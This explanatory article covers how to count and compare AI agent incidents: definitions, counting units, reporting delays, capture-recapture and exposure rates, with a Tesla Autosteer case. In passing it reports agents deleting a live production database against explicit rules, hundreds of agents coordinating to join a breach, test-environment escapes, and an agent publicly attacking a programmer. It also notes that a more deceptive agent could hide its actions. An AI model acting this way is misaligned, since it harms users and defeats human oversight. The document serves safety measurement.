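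The deletion at PocketOS shows how much these definitions differ. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database and the latest backups. The newest backup the company could recover was three months old, and car rental firms lost the bookings they had taken since. The founder had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

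The table applies each definition to that event and to two invented variations. In one, an attacker's hidden instruction causes the same deletion. In the other, a person sees the proposed deletion and blocks it.

| Definition | As it happened | Hidden instruction caused it | A person blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Only if the lost data is serious harm to property | Same | No |
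| California critical safety incident | No | No | No |
| US control incident | Probably yes | No | Near-miss |
| Ezell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| OECD monitor | Incident | Incident | Hazard |

An incident can meet a definition without anyone having a duty to report it. The EU's reporting rules cover only some systems and models, the US practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and an incident would enter the OECD monitor only if a news story covered it. A California regulator could truthfully report no critical safety incidents for a year in which agents deleted a database every week.

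TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for the organisations that agents damage. He sells protection to such organisations, but the criticism is reasonable, since a customer whose database is deleted suffers the same loss whoever gave the instruction. The agencies' choice makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether its model departs from its instructions unprompted, because those cases need different remedies from attacks.

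The operator in the running example would be mistaken to exclude deletions caused by hidden instructions, because the person who approves an agent's actions could stop a deletion whatever its cause. If 2 of the 6 earlier deletions came from hidden instructions, a count of control incidents would omit a third of the events that the safeguard is supposed to prevent. The count would also depend on how well staff investigate. They may record an unexplained deletion as a control incident and remove it months later when they find the hidden instruction, so better investigation alone would lower the count.

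Enkrypt AI defines attribution more broadly in its registry, which includes events that targeted an agent as well as those in which the agent acted. There is no agreement on terms yet. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists consistent terminology for classifying incidents among the topics that more than 400 people discussed at a NIST workshop in May.

### One breach or 700 agents

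OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 the most severe incident the company has seen. The breach injured nobody, so it could count as a critical safety incident under California law only through the deception clause. The number of incidents it counts as also depends on the unit of counting.

Most databases would record the breach, which affected one company, as one entry. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes two models taking part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the behaviour of some 1,200 agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task. It reported in August 2026 that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents coordinated on a shared message board.

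Suppose a register has six incidents in each of two half-years. In the first, one incident is the Hugging Face breach, which involved about 700 agents, and the other five involve one agent each. In the second, all six involve one agent each. Counting events gives 6 and 6, a rate ratio of 1. Counting agents gives about 705 and 6, an apparent fall of 99%. That fall would be highly significant in a Poisson test, but only because the test assumes that the 700 agents acted independently.

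The same problem comes up in less dramatic cases:

- The UK's AI Security Institute described its July tests of advanced agents in one report. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives its findings as 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.
- OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on public sites. That is one disclosure, or 53 postings.
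- A malicious software package from an Anthropic test reached a security vendor and 14 other systems. That is one package, or 15 victims.

The event is usually the best unit for testing whether a policy worked. Runs or agents belong to the same event if they share a cause and could have influenced one another. Separate columns should record the number of agents and victims, because a policy could make breaches much smaller without making them rarer. If OpenAI's next breach involved 3 agents instead of 700, it would still count as one event.

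*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. It cites pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. In such a case, every company involved might file a report, or none might, because no single system had malfunctioned.

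### From dozens to tens of thousands

In September 2026 the public total for agent incidents appeared to grow about a thousandfold. Earlier totals had counted disclosures. A TechRadar article puts the number of accounts of unauthorised actions in training and testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October at roughly 30, and its author's own tally at over 80. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

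The two kinds of total are compatible because their definitions differ in almost every part. Mills's unnamed sources were describing cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include failed attempts as well as successes, and tests as well as real use. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

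Anthropic's figures show how much a rate depends on the choice of tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's behaviour and risks, gives a rate of 1.5% for attempts to escape or tamper with a test environment in experiments where the model couldn't complete the task any other way. In the company's July review, 6 runs, or about 0.004% of the total, involved real intrusions. The first rate is about 350 times the second, but that is little evidence of whether Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than the models in that review, because the first rate counts provoked attempts and the second counts successful intrusions.

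At an incident rate of 1.5%, 20,000 incidents would require about 1.3 million runs. Mills's sources mention hundreds of thousands of test runs "or more" at Anthropic and other companies, so tens of thousands of incidents is believable. But without a published case definition, that figure can't serve as a baseline. If the companies adopt new safeguards and disclose 40 incidents next year, the two numbers would not show that incidents had fallen.

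Even the short public lists follow different rules. ITWeb describes one, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* covers another, a ledger that the security company Manifold compiled partly to see how long companies take to disclose incidents.

| | Vienna database | Manifold's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 30 | 59 (on 30 October 2026) |
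| Period | Since 2022 | July 2025 to September 2026 |
| What belongs in it | Incidents involving autonomous AI agents | Publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operator didn't intend |
| Examples | Unauthorised deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions, interference with shutdown controls | Escapes from test environments, supply-chain compromises |

Manifold's ledger has almost twice as many entries as the Vienna database, from a much shorter period. Its description sounds narrower, since it requires harm and a lack of intent, but it includes escapes from test environments, and people disagree about whether an escape that damages nothing is harmful. How hard each team searched may also affect the counts. An insurer that used the Vienna database last year and Manifold's ledger this year would see a jump in incidents even if agents' behavior had not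 changed.

Other lists differ on whether to include tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it would exclude the Opus 5.5 experiments. It does include 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, so a developer can add to the list by writing a more detailed card. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies only 2% of entries in the AI Incident Database as occurring before a system's release. If the database's editors began accepting every incident from developers' tests, its total could rise quickly with no change in how often released systems cause harm.

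The Orca AI Incident Archive, which the company FlashLabs opened in September, has the widest scope. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) breaks down its 354 records: 138 accidents, 85 pieces of research, 70 policy developments, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports. Only 127 records have confirmed harm, and 25 involve an agent running out of control. The archive has 121 records for 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026. Because a new law can count as a record, passing more laws would raise the total even if they made agents safer.

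### Coding old records again

The repair for a changed definition is to apply both versions to the same events, as the FAA did for fiscal 2007. The result is a comparability ratio:

**comparability ratio = incidents under the new definition ÷ incidents under the old definition**

For the FAA, the ratio is 891 ÷ 370, or 2.41. Health statisticians use the same ratio whenever the International Classification of Diseases changes. US deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell from about 92,000 in 1998 to about 64,000 in 1999, when the country adopted a new edition. The National Center for Health Statistics had coded a large set of older death certificates under both editions and found a new-to-old ratio of about 0.70 for this cause. Since 92,000 × 0.70 is about 64,000, nearly all of the apparent fall came from the new coding rules.

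If there are too many old reports to reread, a random sample is enough. Suppose an industry register has 240 incidents for the year before a policy and 120 for the year after, giving a raw rate ratio of 0.50, but the editors changed the definition of an incident in between. An analyst draws 100 reports at random from all those submitted in the earlier year, including ones the editors rejected, and codes each under both definitions.

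| | Meets the new definition | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meets the old definition | 42 | 18 |
| Doesn't meet it | 6 | 34 |

In this sample, 60 reports meet the old definition and 48 meet the new one, so the comparability ratio is 0.80. The uncertainty comes from the 24 reports on which the definitions disagree. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

**√(reports that meet only one definition ÷ (number meeting old × number meeting new))**

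which is √(24 ÷ (60 × 48)), or 0.091. Multiplying and dividing 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.091) gives a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.96.

Under the new definition, the earlier year would have had about 240 × 0.80 = 192 incidents. The corrected rate ratio is therefore 120 ÷ 192, or 0.63, and the fall is 38% instead of 50%. To get its interval, the analyst adds the variances of the three logarithms: 1/240 for the earlier count, 1/120 for the later one and 0.091² for the comparability ratio. The total is 0.021, which gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83. Treating 0.80 as exact would have given 0.50 to 0.78, which is too narrow. (Both ranges assume independent incidents.)

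The operator in the running example has only 6 old incidents, so it can reread them all. If 4 of them meet the new definition, the comparison becomes 4 against 2, and the p-value rises from 0.29 to 0.69. The operator shouldn't use 4/6 to correct the counts for other years, because the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 22% to 96%.

Old records can also lack the details needed to apply a new definition. The older driver-assistance reports in NHTSA's data include injuries, airbag deployments and towing, so an analyst can remove the crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. For driverless vehicles, the older reports show whether property was damaged but not the cost of the damage, so analysts cannot apply the $1,000 threshold. A wider definition creates a worse problem, because the events it adds may never have been recorded. The FAA could recount 2007 only because its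 staff had been logging surface incidents all along.

When some reports lack the detail needed to apply the new definition, the analyst can code them all as meeting it, then all as not meeting it. If 15 of the 42 reports that seemed to meet both definitions lack that detail, the comparability ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80, and the corrected fall anywhere from 9% to 38%, before allowing for sampling error. With a range that wide, treating the change of definition as the start of a new series is more honest than publishing a corrected figure.

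A ratio from the earlier period can also be wrong for the later one, because the policy may change the mix of events. An approval step probably stops large deletions more often than small edits. A smaller share of the remaining events would then exceed a severity threshold, so a ratio based on the old mix would be too high. Coding the later events under both definitions too solves this problem and gives two complete comparisons. If the count falls by 20% under the old definition and 60% under the new one, the operator should publish both figures and examine which events account for the difference.

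The operator can avoid all this work by freezing its definition before the policy starts. The written definition should include the severity threshold, the scope, the attribution rule, the rule for merging events, and a few borderline cases with the decision on each. Where possible, whoever applies it should not know whether a report comes from before or after the policy. Monetary thresholds need some care because repair costs rise, so a fixed $1,000 limit includes slightly milder crashes every year. If a law or a customer's contract forces a new definition partway through, the operator can use both. For example, it can adopt the October 2026 wording for its official reports and continue the old count until the evaluation is over.

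## Incidents that are missed, withheld or reported late

Even with a frozen definition, staff can count only the events they know about. In the running example, only 6 of the 12 events that met the definition had reached the register when the first half-year's figures were compiled. An incident must pass through more steps to reach a public database than to reach the operator's own register, so there are more points at which it can be left out.

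### From the event to the database

If an agent deletes a table of old bookings that the customer rarely opens, months could pass before anybody notices. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* covers a poll of cybersecurity leaders by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents. Only 31% could monitor their agents in real time, and 24% had found agents in use that nobody had registered. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in alarming results, but a firm is unlikely to be able to count incidents caused by agents it doesn't know about.

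None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue involved an agent that disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. These findings offer limited reassurance, because incidents with erased evidence are the least likely to be catalogued. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

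An engineer who finds the missing table can write an incident report or just restore the table from a backup, which is quicker and raises fewer questions. If the engineer writes one, the company then decides whether to tell anyone outside. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2% of those incidents. Most of these omissions were probably legal, since the filings need to cover only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

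Companies rarely comment publicly on reported AI incidents. The AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a response for only 5.8% of the incidents added since. That figure covers only incidents that were already public, and nobody knows what share of all incidents companies keep to themselves.

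Disclosures can also leave out the facts an evaluation needs. IT Brew reports that the root cause is fully disclosed for 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger, and the exact model and version for 12%. If a developer adds a safeguard to one version of a model, outsiders often can't tell whether a later incident involved that version.

The last step, entry into a database, depends on editors as well as publicity. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests of AI models but listed only the 18 it considered most interesting. Incidents in the AI Incident Database have between 1 and 58 news reports each, and those with only one are much easier to miss.

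These losses compound, so if half of the remaining incidents are lost at each of the four steps (detection, internal report, disclosure and entry), only 1 in 16 reaches the database. If companies then start to disclose three quarters of the incidents they know about instead of half, the number in the database rises by 50%.

### When a policy changes the reporting

Suppose an operator has weaker monitoring than the one in the running example. Its agents cause 24 incidents in half a year, and staff detect a quarter of them, or 6. The operator then adopts a safeguard that halves the true number to 12, together with a monitoring system that catches three quarters of incidents, so staff now record 9. The recorded count has risen by half despite the safeguard, because the detection rate tripled while the true rate halved (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

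A penalty can instead discourage reporting. In the running example, staff report 6 of the 9 incidents they detect. If a new policy cuts a team's bonus for every reported incident, and staff respond by reporting only 3 of the 9, the count halves even though the agents are as dangerous as before. A regulator that fines companies based on their own reports may have the same effect.

Hospital staff sometimes report only a small share of adverse events, meaning harm from medical care. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding these events among 795 patients at three US hospitals. Trained reviewers searched the patients' charts for "triggers", such as an order for an antidote, and read further wherever they found one. They identified 354 adverse events. An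 automated screen of discharge data found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had 4. All the methods together found 393, so staff had reported about 1% of the known events.

When staff report very few adverse events, a small change in reporting can hide a large change in safety. If staff began to report 2% of adverse events instead of 1% while a safety programme halved the number of events, the number of reports would stay the same and the programme would appear to have had no effect.

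Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They recommend that AI policy combine mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. This would probably catch more incidents, but each new channel would also raise the count in the year it opened. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed requiring participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. If the scheme works, its first visible effect should also be more recorded incidents.

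More reports can be a sign of a safer organisation. Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital nursing units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and expected the better-led units to make fewer medication errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Managers can also fix only the problems they hear about, so a unit with many reports may well become safer over time. But a rising count could equally come from more errors.

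The operator could copy the chart reviewers by reading its agents' logs, but its incidents are far rarer than adverse events in hospitals. Classen's team found about one event for every two patients. The operator's agents cause 1.2 incidents per 1,000 tasks, so a random sample of 500 logs would contain no incidents more often than not. Searching all 10,000 logs for a trigger, such as a delete command, and reading only the matches would work better. If staff run the same search on both half-years, the two counts no longer depend on what people chose to report. Outsiders can't do this. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing reporting on agents relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browser history.

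### Counting before the reports are in

Even incidents that become public take time to be disclosed. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure is 70 days. A count of recent incidents is therefore always incomplete, and more so than a count of older ones.

The simplest model of delay is the exponential distribution, in which an undisclosed incident has the same chance of surfacing on each new day however long it has already waited. With a median of 70 days, the share of incidents that have surfaced t days after they happened is

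**1 − 2^(−t ÷ 70)**

The mean delay is 70 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 101 days. For incidents spread evenly over a period that began b days ago and ended a days ago, the average share surfaced is

**1 − 101 × (2^(−a ÷ 70) − 2^(−b ÷ 70)) ÷ (b − a)**

Suppose a policy takes effect on day 0 and changes nothing. On day 90, an analyst compares the 90 days before it with the 90 days after it. By then, 73% of the earlier incidents have surfaced, because they are between 90 and 180 days old, but only 34% of the later ones, which are at most 90 days old. The later count is 0.46 times the earlier one, so incidents appear to have fallen by 54%.

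Such a fall can easily pass a significance test. If 40 incidents really happened in each period, the analyst would expect to see about 29 and 14, and the coin-tossing test gives those counts a p-value of about 0.03. The illusion shrinks if the analyst waits:

| Day of the count | Earlier incidents surfaced | Later incidents surfaced | Apparent fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 73% | 34% | 54% |
| 180 | 89% | 73% | 18% |
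| 270 | 95% | 89% | 7% |
| 360 | 98% | 95% | 3% |

Faster disclosure reduces the apparent fall but does not eliminate it. On day 90, the fall is still 39% with a median delay of 30 days and 11% with a median delay of one week.

The ledger's median disclosure delay is probably too low, because the ledger includes incidents only after they are disclosed. The 30 October edition could include an incident from early September only if the company disclosed it in less than two months. Incidents from the same period that take longer to disclose are missing from that edition. If incidents happened at a constant rate over the ledger's 15 months and delays are exponentially distributed, an observed median of 70 days implies a true median of about 100. The apparent fall on day 90 then becomes 57%.

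The exponential shape is also doubtful. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured delays in the AI Incident Database and found that a log-normal distribution, which allows a few very long delays, fitted better. For incidents involving self-driving cars, their fitted curve has a median of about 17 days, but the mean delay in the data was 170 days. A log-normal curve with the same spread but Manifold's median would reduce the apparent fall on day 90 to about a third. It would also leave about a quarter of incidents undisclosed after a year, so waiting would never quite complete the record. Delays also differ by type of incident. The median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

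One correction needs no assumption about the shape of the delay distribution. The analyst counts the earlier incidents that had surfaced by day 0 and the later ones that had surfaced by day 90, so that incidents in both periods have had the same time to surface. In the example, 34% of each have surfaced and the false fall disappears. However, both counts miss two thirds of the incidents, leaving about 14 in each. The method also fails if the policy changes the delays.

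Every such correction needs the date on which an incident happened. Allmendinger and colleagues had a start date for 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents and had to use the date of the database record for the other 865. They found that their results held under either date, but the results of a policy evaluation might not. Suppose a policy immediately halves the true rate of incidents. If analysts count incidents by date of disclosure, reports of older incidents keep arriving during the 90 days after the policy, and the count for that period falls by only 17%. Reporting delay can therefore hide a real effect when analysts count by date of disclosure, and it can also produce a false effect when they count by date of occurrence.

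### The reporting triangle

Insurers and epidemiologists account for reporting delays with a reporting triangle, a table with one row for each period in which incidents occurred and one column for each period elapsed since then. This invented register covers a year of reporting, and its figures are cumulative.

| Incidents that happened in | By the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
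|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January–March | 10 | 22 | 27 | 30 |
| April–June | 11 | 23 | 28 | |
| July–September | 9 | 21 | | |
| October–December | 10 | | | |

The rate of incidents didn't change over the year, although at the end of December the register shows 30, 28, 21 and 10 for the four quarters. The later totals are lower because some incidents haven't been reported yet. For the first three quarters combined, the register had 30 incidents by the end of the quarter in which they happened and 66 one quarter later, so totals grew by a factor of 2.2. The next two growth factors are 55 ÷ 45, or 1.22, and 30 ÷ 27, or 1.11. Multiplying the 10 incidents for October to December by all three factors gives an estimate of 30. The estimates for the second and third quarters, which are also incomplete, are 31 and 29.

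This works if incidents surface independently and the pattern of delays stays the same over time. But agent incidents often surface in batches. The 24 incidents that METR took from public sources came from four documents: 13 from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 7 and 1 from the cards for two other Claude models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. They therefore provide closer to four observations of reporting delay than 24.

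If one such document comes out in December and adds 10 incidents from that quarter, the last row rises from 10 to 20 and the estimate from 30 to 60. The method multiplies the whole batch by three, as if two more documents of the same size were still to come. If a company instead holds back 5 of the original 10 incidents for its annual report, the estimate drops from 30 to 15. More sophisticated models can widen the uncertainty to allow for batches, but they can't predict when a company will finish its next internal review.

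A policy that sets a reporting deadline causes a different error. The EU AI Act, for example, requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type. If a rule made companies disclose every new incident after exactly 15 days, 83% of the incidents in the 90 days after it would have been disclosed by day 90, compared with 73% of those in the 90 days before. An unchanged number of incidents would appear to have risen by 14%, and growth factors from before the rule would inflate the later count much further. Abraham and colleagues corrected their recent months for delay with a single distribution, but because delays can change in this way, they recommend that future models let them vary over time.

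### Estimating what two registers missed

Some incidents are never reported, and models of reporting delay cannot account for them. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both.

Say one register has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear in both. The second register contains 12 of the first one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 30 entries imply a total of 100:

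**estimated total = entries in first register × entries in second ÷ entries in both**

The two registers list 58 different incidents between them, so an estimated total of 100 means that 42 incidents appear in neither. This estimate is imprecise because the registers share only 12 entries. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

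The method assumes that an incident's presence in one register doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. Registers that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose the press covers 100 of 200 incidents, and two registers search the press independently. One finds 40 of the covered incidents and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimate is again 100, which includes only the incidents in the news and misses the 100 that no journalist covered. If one register's editors also copy from the other and the overlap rises to 24, the estimate falls to 50.

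The public registers of agent incidents draw on many of the same sources. PointGuard AI (2026), a security company, names the AI Incident Database as one of the sources for its own tracker. *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue* describes a register from Oso, another vendor, that consolidates publicly documented incidents, and Enkrypt AI requires a published source for each record. The overlap between any two registers could at best indicate how many incidents are public. That estimate could also be too high. If editors fail to recognise 4 of the 12 shared incidents because the entries describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

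The operator has better lists to compare, because its staff's reports and its customers' complaints arise more or less separately. Suppose staff recorded 6 deletions, customers complained about 4, and 2 were on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 4 ÷ 2, or 12, which happens to be right. It would have been 8 with one more match and 24 with one fewer. Large deletions are also more likely to appear on both lists, which pushes the estimate down.

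### California's crash reports and the news

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check a news-fed record against a mandatory one. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a collision within ten days, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. (They date the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which would be 74 months.)

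The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the database were just late, shifting it back in time should have improved the match. The best shift, of two months, raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

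The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases according to the level and trend of incidents, separately for each record. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The database had no incidents for 54% of the months, although the state's record put none of those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase.

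The most informative case for policy evaluation is Cruise, a driverless taxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's record fell to almost nothing because its cars had stopped driving. But the series built from news reports rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the six months after the suspension, which the researchers attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise could be chance, since none of the 17 events they tested had a significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Still, someone judging the suspension by the database would have seen no sign that it worked.

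Missing reports explain only part of the mismatch. The database's series included incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human, so the two records covered partly different incidents. Counts of 0 to 4 a month are also so noisy that the correlation would be modest even if journalists covered a constant share of crashes. But the practical warning still applies, because anyone who uses the database to track policy faces the same two problems.

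Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about expert judgement. By reading the news reports behind the database's entries, they identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022 and its exit in 2023, without using the state's data. But they presumably already knew the industry's history, so it is hard to say how much the database contributed.

### More incidents or more talk

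No agency collects mandatory reports on AI agents as California does for self-driving cars, so researchers have looked for other ways to separate the number of incidents from the amount of attention they get. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried this with posts on X in *Scheming in the wild*. They define "scheming" as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers or users didn't intend, and they also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

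The nearly 700 incidents mentioned earlier come from this study. Its software collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words for scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

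| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---:|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts with a score of at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). But the total of 698 incidents is sensitive to the threshold. 516 of them scored exactly 5, so a minimum score of 6 would have left 182.

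Duplicate posts also had to be merged, since a single incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software wrongly combined six separate cases of Claude deleting data, which the researchers split by hand.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were just talking more about AI over the same period. Posts that passed the first screen grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,400, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. Incidents as a share of screened posts therefore nearly tripled. If the growth in screened posts accounted for all of the increase in people's tendency to report incidents, the remaining factor of 2.9 would reflect a real rise in incidents.

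This check is sensible, and few incident counts include one like it, but the volume of discussion may not track people's willingness to post evidence. Developers who see a widely shared screenshot of an agent misbehaving may start to recognise similar behaviour and post their own examples. Each of those posts is a new incident that merging would not remove, and it raises the 319 by a far larger proportion than the 53,400. The study's highest-scoring incident, in which an agent published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, attracted attention in mid-February, within the final month.

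An agent that hid its actions better would lead to fewer posts about them, so a more deceptive model could lower the incident count. Confidentiality rules prevent many professional developers from sharing what they see, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the true number of incidents to be higher than they counted. They don't claim that models became more inclined to scheme, since wider use of agents could also explain the rise.

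## Rates need a measure of exposure

Wider use of agents could explain the rise in posts about scheming, but we can't tell how much of the rise it explains without measuring that use. For self-driving cars, exposure can be measured in miles driven. Companies reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage to the US road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. By that estimate, the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The same could happen with agents. If incidents rose from 6 in 10,000 tasks to 12 in 40,000, the count would double but the rate would halve, from 0.6 to 0.3 per 1,000 tasks.

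The mileage is much less certain than the crash count. The researchers estimated the industry's 2025 mileage by dividing the distance driven by Waymo, the largest company, by Waymo's share of the industry. For that share, they averaged two estimates, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using 68% alone gives a rate of about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and 49% gives about 4.4, so the rate fell either way. The regulator also stopped requiring reports of the mildest crashes in June 2025, but this could explain the whole fall only if it removed about 740 crashes from the count in half a year, which seems unlikely.

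### Tesla's missing miles

In May 2016, a Tesla drove under a lorry in Florida while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on, and the driver died. The US regulator, NHTSA, investigated and found no defect. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), also compared airbag deployments per mile before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. It reported that the crash rate fell by almost 40%. Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* gives the two rates as 1.3 and 0.8 per million miles. Both rates covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the result the day the report came out, and the company cited it again in 2018 after another driver died while using Autopilot.

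The regulator did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind the rates. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017, sued, and received them in November 2018. Its report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), attributes the 40% fall to the treatment of missing mileage.

The regulator had asked Tesla for each car's mileage at the time Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last one before installation and the first one after it. For 5,714 cars the two readings matched, so the mileage at installation was known. For the rest, the readings differed or at least one was missing.

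| Readings around installation | Cars | Airbag deployments before | Million miles counted before | Airbag deployments after | Million miles counted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

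Dividing the totals gives 1.33 deployments per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier deployments happened in cars for which the regulator had counted no miles before Autosteer, which inflated the earlier rate. Leaving them out lowers that rate to 1.05 and reduces the fall to 22%.

The regulator also erred by leaving out of both periods about 58 million miles that some cars had driven between their two readings. Assigning all of those miles to the later period would increase the overall fall to 51%, while assigning them all to the earlier period would turn it into a rise of about 16%. The gaps were largest among cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that the earlier total was missing more miles. Quality Control Systems Corp. notes that the safety improvement would have looked even greater if Tesla had lost more of the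 mileage data.

Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the rate rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. The 95% interval for this rate ratio runs from about 1.04 to 2.4, so chance is not a very good explanation. But there are other reasons to doubt that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available never received it and so never entered the data, which makes the earlier rate too low. The cars with complete records also weren't typical, since their rate after installation was well above the 0.70 for all the other cars. The company itself warned that it couldn't vouch for the data, since its statistical model implied that cars became less likely to crash the further they drove.

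Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, tried to estimate the missing miles (Bishop, 2019, in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*). He assumed that the crash rate for all the cars before Autosteer was at most 0.90 per million miles, the upper end of his range for the complete records. This implied about 31 million missing miles. He subtracted them from the later total, got a later rate of 0.93, and concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference. Most of the missing miles had never been in the later total, so he probably shouldn't have subtracted them. Without the subtraction, the later rate is 0.81, which still supports his conclusion because it is within his range of about 0.63 to 0.90 for the earlier rate. However, his conclusion depends on the assumption that cars with incomplete records had the same earlier crash rate as cars with complete ones.

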